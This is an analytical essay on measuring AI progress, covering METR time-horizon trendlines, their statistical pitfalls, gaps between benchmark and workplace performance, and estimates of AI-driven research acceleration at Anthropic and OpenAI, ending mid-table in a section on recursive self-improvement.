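Most trendlines include only models that set a record when they came out. This tracks the frontier, but it favours measurements that are too high by chance. Suppose testers measure four equally capable models with a random error of 0.8 doublings each. The best result will be about 0.8 doublings too high on average. With 12 such models, it will be 1.3 too high. If this error stays constant, it doesn't change the trendline's slope. But if testers go from measuring four models to 12, the record rises by about half a doubling, even though no model is better. That equals two months of progress if capability doubles every four months.

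METR's choice of which models to test adds to this effect. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR adds models it expects to push the frontier. If a run of new models looked disappointing, METR might not test them, and the chart would have a gap instead of a flat stretch.

Model releases also come in bursts. Of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September table, six came out in the seven months from November 2025 and seven in the 13 months before. An ordinary fit gives every model equal weight, so the busy months count for more. Epoch AI dealt with this in its April test by preparing the data in four ways: record-setters only; the main numbered models from three companies, whether or not they set records; the best score on each day; and daily values on straight lines between records. The main conclusions were the same each time, so neither record-setting nor bursts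 can easily explain the acceleration.

Changing the tasks or the starting date can look like a change in the pace of progress. When METR released its new tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* cited the fall in doubling time from seven months to about three and a half as confirmation that progress had sped up. But most of the fall came from leaving out the years before 2024, and the new tasks accounted for only 20 days of it.

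Commenters on the same post saw the opposite change in the 80% horizons, with fast progress up to o3, in April 2025, and slower progress after it, with Claude Opus 4.6 on the slower line. That pattern soon disappeared when Claude Mythos Preview had a much longer 80% horizon. A break seen by eye near the end of a chart depends on two or three models, so the next model can make it disappear.

Searching for a break by computer doesn't remove the problem. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a program tried 5,000 possible break dates on 17 record-setting models and selected 8 April 2024. Two lines joined at that date beat a single line on both AIC and BIC, which penalize extra parameters. However, a search over thousands of dates has more freedom to match noise than one ordinary parameter, so these penalties tend to be too lenient. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on random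 resamples, and the joined lines won on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for when it did.

People use the date of the break to identify its cause. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, after that interval had ended. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found the same mismatch in METR's data. In several thousand trials that each left out a random fifth of the models, the break usually fell between late February and early May 2024. But when Epoch AI searched METR's data for a break, the best-fitting date was October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%.

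Part of the mismatch may come from the shape of the curve. Joined lines can't jump, so if reasoning models brought a sudden gain in September, the best joined lines would have to start climbing months earlier to reach it. In the forum post, fitting separate lines, which can jump, made reasoning models seem a good explanation again. But some models without long reasoning, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may already have been on the faster trend. A commenter suggested that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had begun to help before reasoning models appeared. The break date alone can't show whether reasoning models caused the faster trend.

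### Horizons measured against human reliability

Some forecasters argue that progress is already superexponential, and that METR's fixed success rate hides this. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with METR's human testers instead of with a fixed 50% or 80% success rate. A logistic curve fitted to the testers' results gives them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes. But their success rate falls more slowly with task length, so they do better than GPT-5 on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. This length, where the two curves cross, is GPT-5's human-relative horizon.

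If α is a curve's log-odds of success on a one-minute task and β is how fast the log-odds fall as tasks get longer, the curves cross where

log *t* = (α_model − α_human) / (β_model − β_human)

The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The post also used AIC to compare an exponential trend with a hyperbolic one. The two were about equally well supported for METR's horizon, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but the hyperbolic curve had a weight of 0.99 for the human-relative horizon. That curve implied that models would beat METR's testers at every task length by September 2026.

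Then METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5. The previous leader, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes. Opus 4.5's was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The author warns against taking that number literally but considers it a sign of hyperbolic growth.

The formula can produce such a leap even when models improve smoothly. If the advantage on one-minute tasks stays the same, halving the gap between the model's slope and the testers' squares the horizon, measured in minutes. Starting from 440 minutes, the first halving gives about 194,000 minutes, or 1.6 working years, and the second gives roughly 71,000 calendar years. Opus 4.5's slope was 0.40 and the testers' was 0.38, so a small error in either would greatly change the estimated horizon.

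The human curve is also unreliable because, according to METR, its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The curve gives them a 22% success rate at 16 hours. If better-motivated people would succeed 50% of the time, Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 444 billion minutes to 36, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39. The predicted date for overtaking people moves only to late December 2026. The author takes this as a sign that the forecast is robust, but both extrapolations assume the same hyperbolic shape, which is the point in dispute.

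A more basic problem is that a model can lengthen its human-relative horizon by doing worse. If it fails more short tasks while its record on long ones stays the same, its curve becomes flatter and crosses the human curve at a longer task length. This seems to be part of what happened with Opus 4.5, whose estimated success on the shortest tasks was slightly below that of earlier models. METR compared fitting methods and found that one slope shared by all models predicted best. With a shared slope, the gap in the formula is constant, and steady gains in ability produce ordinary exponential growth. The superexponential result therefore depends on differences in slope that may be mostly noise. The model-selection result is also fragile, because the AIC weights depend strongly on which models are in the sample, as the author acknowledges. The author excluded GPT-2 and GPT-3, for which METR had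 to work around missing data.

The post is right that a fixed 50% success rate is not the same as human ability, and a model could match people at long tasks while failing most of them. To turn this point into evidence about the trendline, METR would need to time well-paid, well-motivated people on long tasks and record their failures as carefully as their successes.

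## Comparing benchmark trends with real work

Nearly all the trendlines so far measure performance on tasks that a computer can score. At work, people often get tasks with unclear goals and wait weeks to find out whether they did them well. AI models could improve quickly on the first kind of task but slowly on the second. When METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, it said that capabilities were increasing very rapidly "in some sense", but conceded that the link to real-world impact was unclear.

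### Constant and widening gaps

Suppose that, at the same success rate, models can do 9-hour tasks on a benchmark but only 16-minute tasks at work. The gap is about 33-fold. If both horizons double at the same rate, the gap stays constant, and real work reaches each milestone a fixed time after the benchmark does. For a gap *G* and a doubling time *d*,

delay = *d* × log₂ *G*

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's latest pace, one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would be 18 months behind.

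If the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, the gap between them widens and real work is on a different trendline. This illustrative table starts from a 33-fold gap and assumes the benchmark horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time on real work | Time until real work reaches today's benchmark horizon | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 33-fold |
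| 5 months | 25 months | about 120-fold |
| 7 months | 3 years | about 310-fold |
| 19 months | 8 years | about 1,400-fold |

If the first row is right, a forecaster can keep the benchmark trendline and push every date back by a year and a half. If the last row is right, the benchmark is almost useless for predicting when models will be able to do a given job. A single measurement of the gap can't show which row is right.

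### The critics' case against METR's tasks

METR knew from the start that its tasks were tidier than real ones. In its original paper, it scored every task of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness factors", which are ways real work tends to be harder. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result, because those tasks are the most realistic. The result is good evidence of a gap, but a low success rate at one point in time doesn't show that models are improving more slowly on messy tasks.

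Marcus makes a similar point about what the chart covers in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He writes that a 16-hour horizon for software doesn't mean a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss the plot.

METR's own tests in other fields support him. In January, METR (2026) published a note on what the time-horizon measure can't do, written by one of the original paper's main authors. It reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, where the model works by looking at the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes. If the gap stayed constant, visual computer use would lag software by 19 to 24 months at the latest pace of progress METR measured.

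Witkin's other main objection is to the human times. He criticises METR for using a small sample of its staff's peers and for paying them by the hour, with one bonus for succeeding and another for being the fastest. Since only one person per task could win the speed bonus, he argues that the average tester earned more by working slowly. The testers also had little background on the tasks. In recordings of 50 attempts, METR found that people spent 25–75% of their time on the short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

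When METR gave testers issues from its own code, its engineers fixed the same issues 5 to 18 times faster. A "five-hour task" may therefore take less than an hour for someone who knows the code, which is the person an AI model would have to replace.

The January note accepts that top engineers would be faster, but says that timing every task consistently mattered most. It also argues that because METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, even errors that grow with task length would not change the long-run doubling time much. Witkin replies that experts would probably speed up the long tasks most, since nobody can do a one-minute task much faster, and that a better sample of testers would therefore flatten the trend.

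If the recorded times for the longest tasks are too high, progress has been slower than the trend suggests. Six years of doubling every seven months is about ten doublings. If the longest tasks really took a fifth of the recorded time and the shortest were accurate, 2.3 of those doublings would disappear and the doubling time would rise to nine months. If they took an eighteenth, it would rise to twelve. Progress would still be exponential, but much slower. The same error would distort an estimate for a single year more. According to the January note, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, since people have timed few of the longer tasks.

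These objections mostly concern the size of the gap, but there is also reason to expect it to widen. Developers can use any task that a computer can score for reinforcement learning, so models get heavy practice at tasks like METR's. The January note acknowledges that, to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to do the hard work of writing tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on. *How to game the METR plot* says the plot is unlikely to generalise because it "measures exactly what the labs are focusing on". If companies train more on checkable tasks every year and little of that skill carries over to other work, the gap will grow. To check this, forecasters need success rates on real tasks at several dates.

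### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published such a series for its own research staff. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These are tasks that researchers gave to coding agents in the course of their work. Their lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, and a task counts as a success if the agent completed it on its own. An agent that does most of a job before a researcher takes over may therefore save hours without raising the success rate. OpenAI had reported in September that four-to-eight-hour jobs still needed a human to step in more than half the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The success rate can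 also overstate the time saved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others that TechRadar and the Russian site ixbt.com (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026) took from the report. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, measured from August to October. The rest are narrower types of task.

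| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

With differences this large, a change in what researchers delegate can look like a change in the agents' ability. Suppose that agents never improve and researchers give them only the first and last kinds of work in the table. If monitoring rises from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%. OpenAI warns that a change in the mix of tasks may explain part of the improvement it reported.

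The mix of tasks can also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder and harder tasks of the same length until the failures become annoying. The success rate would then partly measure how much failure researchers tolerate. A benchmark avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks.

Even these data provide little evidence about the part of research that is hardest to check. OpenAI's September report sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating results. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), agents did more in every phase than at the start of the year, but high-level planning remained rare. If researchers seldom ask agents to choose a direction, poor choices will hardly affect the success rate.

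### Naam's case for a widening gap

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses this kind of data to argue that the benchmark charts are wrong about both the present and the future. Naam estimates that AI agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. For models with the same ECI scores, METR's chart would suggest 80% horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

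The gap between benchmark and workplace performance is real. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself says its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. But some of the 33-fold difference at OpenAI may come from whose hours are counted. METR counts the hours taken by testers who had never seen the code, whereas an estimate for a task at OpenAI may assume a researcher who knows it well. If such researchers are 5 to 18 times faster, as METR's engineers were, the remaining gap is about 2-fold to 7-fold. Naam puts the difference between experts and testers at up to tenfold and treats the full gaps as too large for this to explain. But a tenfold difference would explain most of them, leaving a gap of about 3-fold at OpenAI and 4-fold at Google.

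An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could have done. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible request, and sometimes its tools break. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the success curve is as shallow as OpenAI's October figures imply, that would cut a 16-minute horizon to 2 minutes. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for this and says the size of the correction doesn't change his main conclusions.

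The most important claim for the trendline is that the gap is widening. Google published its success rates for only one period, so the evidence comes from OpenAI, which reports two success rates each for March and October. These are enough for an illustrative test. We can treat each range of task lengths as a single task at its geometric midpoint (170 minutes for two to four hours, 339 minutes for four to eight hours), then draw METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month.

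In March the success rates were 23% and 13%, which give a slope β of 1.0 and a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. In October they were 46% and 35%, which give a slope of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of 133 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled every five months, but the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 19 months. The March and October figures are in the second and last rows of the table of widening gaps.

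The same data give two trendlines because the curve became flatter. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. Faster improvement on the longer tasks helps people who use the agents, but it also makes the curve shallower, which lowers its estimate for very short tasks. METR warns in its January note that its curve has this flaw because it has too few parameters to fit the top and the bottom separately.

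The 80% horizon is also an extrapolation here, because all four success rates are below 50%. If October's rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37%, it would be less than 10 minutes, and agents would seem to have gotten worse since March. The 50% horizon would be between 126 and 139 minutes in both cases.

The two months could instead share one slope, as in the version of METR's method that best predicted results left out of the fit. A slope of 0.83, the average of the two months' slopes, matches all four of OpenAI's success rates to within about 1.5 percentage points.

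| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 min | 133 min | 5 months |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 50%, shared slope | 37 min | 150 min | 3.5 months |
| 80%, shared slope | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

With a shared slope, real work at OpenAI keeps pace with METR's latest trend, and the gap between them stays constant. Success rates that differ by only one or two percentage points can therefore fit an 80% horizon that doubles every 3.5 months or one that doubles every 19 months. A change in task mix could cause a much larger difference in success rates.

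This doesn't refute Naam, because he uses OpenAI's monthly series, which shows how agents did on tasks of different lengths. Direct results on short tasks are better evidence about the 80% horizon than a curve extended from long ones. But his comparison of growth rates covers only four months, and both of his horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a slight change in reliability could change the 80% horizon a lot. Any single value would then be imprecise, but slow growth would also be more surprising, because even small improvements should have lengthened the horizon quickly.

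Naam's figures matter to anyone who wants to hand over short tasks without checking the results, because slow growth at 80% success would delay that use by years. They are weaker evidence that progress on research tasks in general has departed from the benchmark trend. On the longer tasks, where OpenAI reports actual success rates, its agents improved about as fast as one would expect from METR's chart, or somewhat more slowly.

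### Tasks that call for judgment

In its November 2026 update, METR tried to directly measure work that is harder to check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments, and their ratings were worse than people's. The second task resembles one that METR (2026) used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had already rated.

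Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true if the bar stands for acceptable work, because an acceptable design can still add nothing to what METR's researchers already have.

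Models therefore seem to have improved at this task within a year, which is evidence against the view that progress is confined to work a computer can score. But ratings like "clearly below" and "borderline above" can't be converted into a growth rate, because the steps between them have no fixed size. The ratings also depend on the taste of a few researchers. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

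Progress in judgment could matter more than its share of working time suggests. Suppose a project consists of 90 hours of engineering and 10 hours of deciding what to do and whether the results make sense. If agents do all the engineering almost instantly, the project still takes a person 10 hours, so it is at most ten times as fast. After that, engineering benchmark scores could keep rising on trend, but research would get no faster until models also improved at the work in the remaining 10 hours.

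### Developers working with and without AI

METR has also measured how using AI affects the time people take to do tasks, as well as whether agents can finish tasks alone. From February to June 2025, it ran a randomised trial with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time already had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's chart.

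A second trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

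A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken the original group 119 minutes with it in early 2025. In the second trial, it would have taken the returning developers 82 minutes with AI, 31% less than the original group. METR estimates that AI time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after it published its first results in March 2025. We can't tell from these numbers whether the gap between benchmark and workplace widened, because a horizon and a time saving measure different things. A horizon can double indefinitely, but AI can't save more than 100% of the time a task takes. METR adds in its January note that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

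METR considers the second trial's results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusing easier. In surveys, 30–50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

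Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves 25% of the total time. But if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the saving are probably a lower bound.

This bias would also distort a trend, because developers hold back more tasks as AI becomes more useful. Repeated trials could then show time savings that level off while the true savings keep growing. A forecaster who compared those results with METR's horizons would see a widening gap caused by the trial's design. Trials also can't measure how many minutes a task took when developers run several agents at once, because the developers often work on something else while they wait.

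METR has described the evidence with varying confidence. Its February update calls the data only very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has increased, while its *Progress Report* (2026) says they suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". The speed-up has plausibly increased, since METR's conversations with developers pointed the same way. The size of the increase remains unknown, and the intervals for the original trial and the returning developers overlap.

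METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive trials, or give every developer the same fixed tasks so nobody can hold back the ones that suit AI. It could also assign whole developers, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from choosing tasks based on which condition they might get, but even fewer people would agree to work without AI for the whole trial.

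## Checking for acceleration inside the laboratories

METR's trials tested whether AI saves developers time on single tasks. They can't show whether those savings lead to better AI models sooner, because the models are developed inside a few companies that keep most of their records private. Outsiders see only the models these companies release, on dates the companies choose.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. If every model came out three months after its training ended, the public trendline would run three months late but have the right slope. A changing delay distorts the slope. If the delay grew from two months to five over a year, the public would see only nine months of the company's progress in those twelve months, and an internal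 pace that had risen by a third would look unchanged. If the delay shrank, a steady pace would look like acceleration.

Public scores also don't show what caused a speed-up. A company might improve its models faster because it hired more researchers, bought more chips, had a good idea or used AI to do the research. These causes lead to different forecasts, since only the use of AI gives a reason to expect the pace to keep rising as the models get better.

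### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

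Zvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, measures of how efficiently Anthropic turned that power into ability, and staff numbers, with notes on who had contributed which advances. METR also saw how much code people wrote, how much they spent on AI agents, and what they said in internal surveys. Interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data. Even so, Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* reports METR as saying that the company shared more than the two had first agreed.

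The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so an AECI point is not the same size as a point on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores and comparing their slopes.

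On this measure, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* cites METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR also considered evidence it can't publish, and judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

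That judgment is wider than the interval because the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty about the method. According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis choices. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

The figures Anthropic had published were less than a doubling. The table lists them beside METR's. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

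| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | less than 2 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, AECI with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

According to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher than the 1.7 on the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Leaving out such models should lower the figure if public models lag behind internal ones and the pace of progress has recently risen.

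For the August figure, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true value could plausibly exceed 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

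The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July. A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company is above or below 2, and a report that gives only "above" or "below" doesn't show how close the estimate was to the threshold.

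### A slow start, catching up and a change of leader

A speed-up is the ratio of the new pace to the old one, so it depends equally on both. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20% higher than in those years, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces METR's text in German, lists other possible errors in both directions. The speed-up could be smaller than it looks because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, where models improve fastest. It could also be larger, because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world, and because some growth rates have recently risen again.

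Earlier evidence rested on very few models. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of extra progress, but Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. Sceptics suggested that Mythos was a fluke, or that an unusually large training run had brought forward gains that would have come later. The unreleased models weaken both explanations, because Anthropic can't keep bringing forward the same gains.

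Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough estimate of how much this contributed. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored about 150, while Gemini 3 Pro led with 154. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 173.4. Anthropic's best score therefore rose by about 23 points and the frontier by 19, so roughly a sixth of Anthropic's gain was catching up. This calculation is only illustrative, because it compares different editions of the index, and revisions may account for several points. Still, it suggests that catching up was too small to explain a doubling by itself. If catching up was important, Anthropic's pace should slow now that it leads.

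METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models is consistent with a smaller, industry-wide speed-up. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Its data may understate how good Anthropic's older models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, and then including the competitors' scores would make the comparison worse.

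A frontier trendline can bend upward even if no company speeds up. The frontier is the best model from any company at a given time, so its slope rises when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth rate rises towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increases, even though each company grows at a steady rate. METR avoided this problem in its main estimate by comparing Anthropic only with its own past.

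OpenAI puts its own models' progress at 16.4 index points a year. If its points are the same size as Epoch AI's, that is slightly faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI found for the public frontier, but far from double. OpenAI's researchers nonetheless use AI heavily. In October, each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

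These figures are compatible if much of the agents' work does little to improve the next model, or if something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits research. The effect may also be delayed, because a model released in the autumn is built on research from months before, when the agents did much less.

### Separating AI from staff, spending and compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the added pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic's models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025. METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain and that other factors probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025.

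To make such an estimate, an analyst has to divide progress among its causes. The simplest version is

*g* = *c* + *s*

where *g* is the yearly gain in ability, *c* is the part that comes from more training compute and *s* is the part that comes from better algorithms and methods. Ho and colleagues' central estimates for the industry were about 0.25 units a year for *c* and 0.3 for *s*. To double *g* from 0.55 to 1.1 without changing *c*, researchers would have to raise *s* to 0.85, so better methods would have to arrive 2.8 times as fast.

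Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar factor of 2.5 to 3 and then asks how much faster researchers would have to work to reach it. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster doesn't speed up discovery in proportion. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is the square root of their product. Tripling that rate with the same experiment compute then takes nine times the labour.

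Good ideas also get harder to find, and a company that finds them faster runs out of the easy ones sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if they lived through ten days for every day outside the company.

Her answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If *s* rises 2.8-fold, labour must increase eightfold at a weight of 0.5, about fourfold at 0.7, and more than thirtyfold at 0.3. Nobody outside the companies has the records needed to choose between these weights.

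Anthropic's staff report gains of about the size Cotra calculated. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive on average, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and people who finish their own work faster may just spend the time saved waiting for experiments or colleagues.

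People also mean different things by "12 times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes an earlier claim of a fourfold gain strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. OpenAI asked its staff what they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months, and reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. At 12 times, a team should be willing to give up 92% of its people. The two companies asked different questions about different models, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 is a good reason to distrust a multiplier from a quick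 poll.

Formal surveys can mislead too. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used to argue that a model was not close to automating research. It found problems with the sample size, the framing and the answer options, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Records of code are harder to exaggerate but don't measure research directly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that, if the new code is as good as the old, researchers' output has more than doubled. The factor is much smaller than eight because coding is only part of research. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in research and everything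 else stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or two, times the research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models did the rating. If that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%. That agrees with METR's finding that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

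OpenAI's researchers made a similar distinction when they said where the main ideas behind their models came from. According to Infobae, those who worked on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, they said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. If models begin to supply ideas as well as labour, records like these should show it before an index does.

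The main rival explanation, which Naam takes from Imas and Garicano, is faster growth in spending and other inputs. This could explain an acceleration even if training compute grew no faster than before. Suppose staff and experiment compute normally double every year, just enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. If both quadruple instead, research effort ends the year at twice its usual level, and better methods arrive twice as fast without any help from AI.

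METR had data on headcount and on compute in several areas, so it could look for such an effect. Cotra assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, in which case hiring can't be the explanation. To test the 80% figure, a reader would need yearly data on staff, experiment compute and spending on agents, along with an estimate of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for its attribution.

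### When a speed-up feeds itself

In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* on METR's research site. The paper models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

In such a loop, better AI adds to the research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort than the one before. Suppose each doubling of AI ability requires *k* times as much research effort as the last and multiplies the available effort by *m*. Each doubling then takes *k*/*m* times as long as the one before.

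| Effort needed (*k*) | Effort gained (*m*) | Time for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 15% longer than the last | the speed-up fades |
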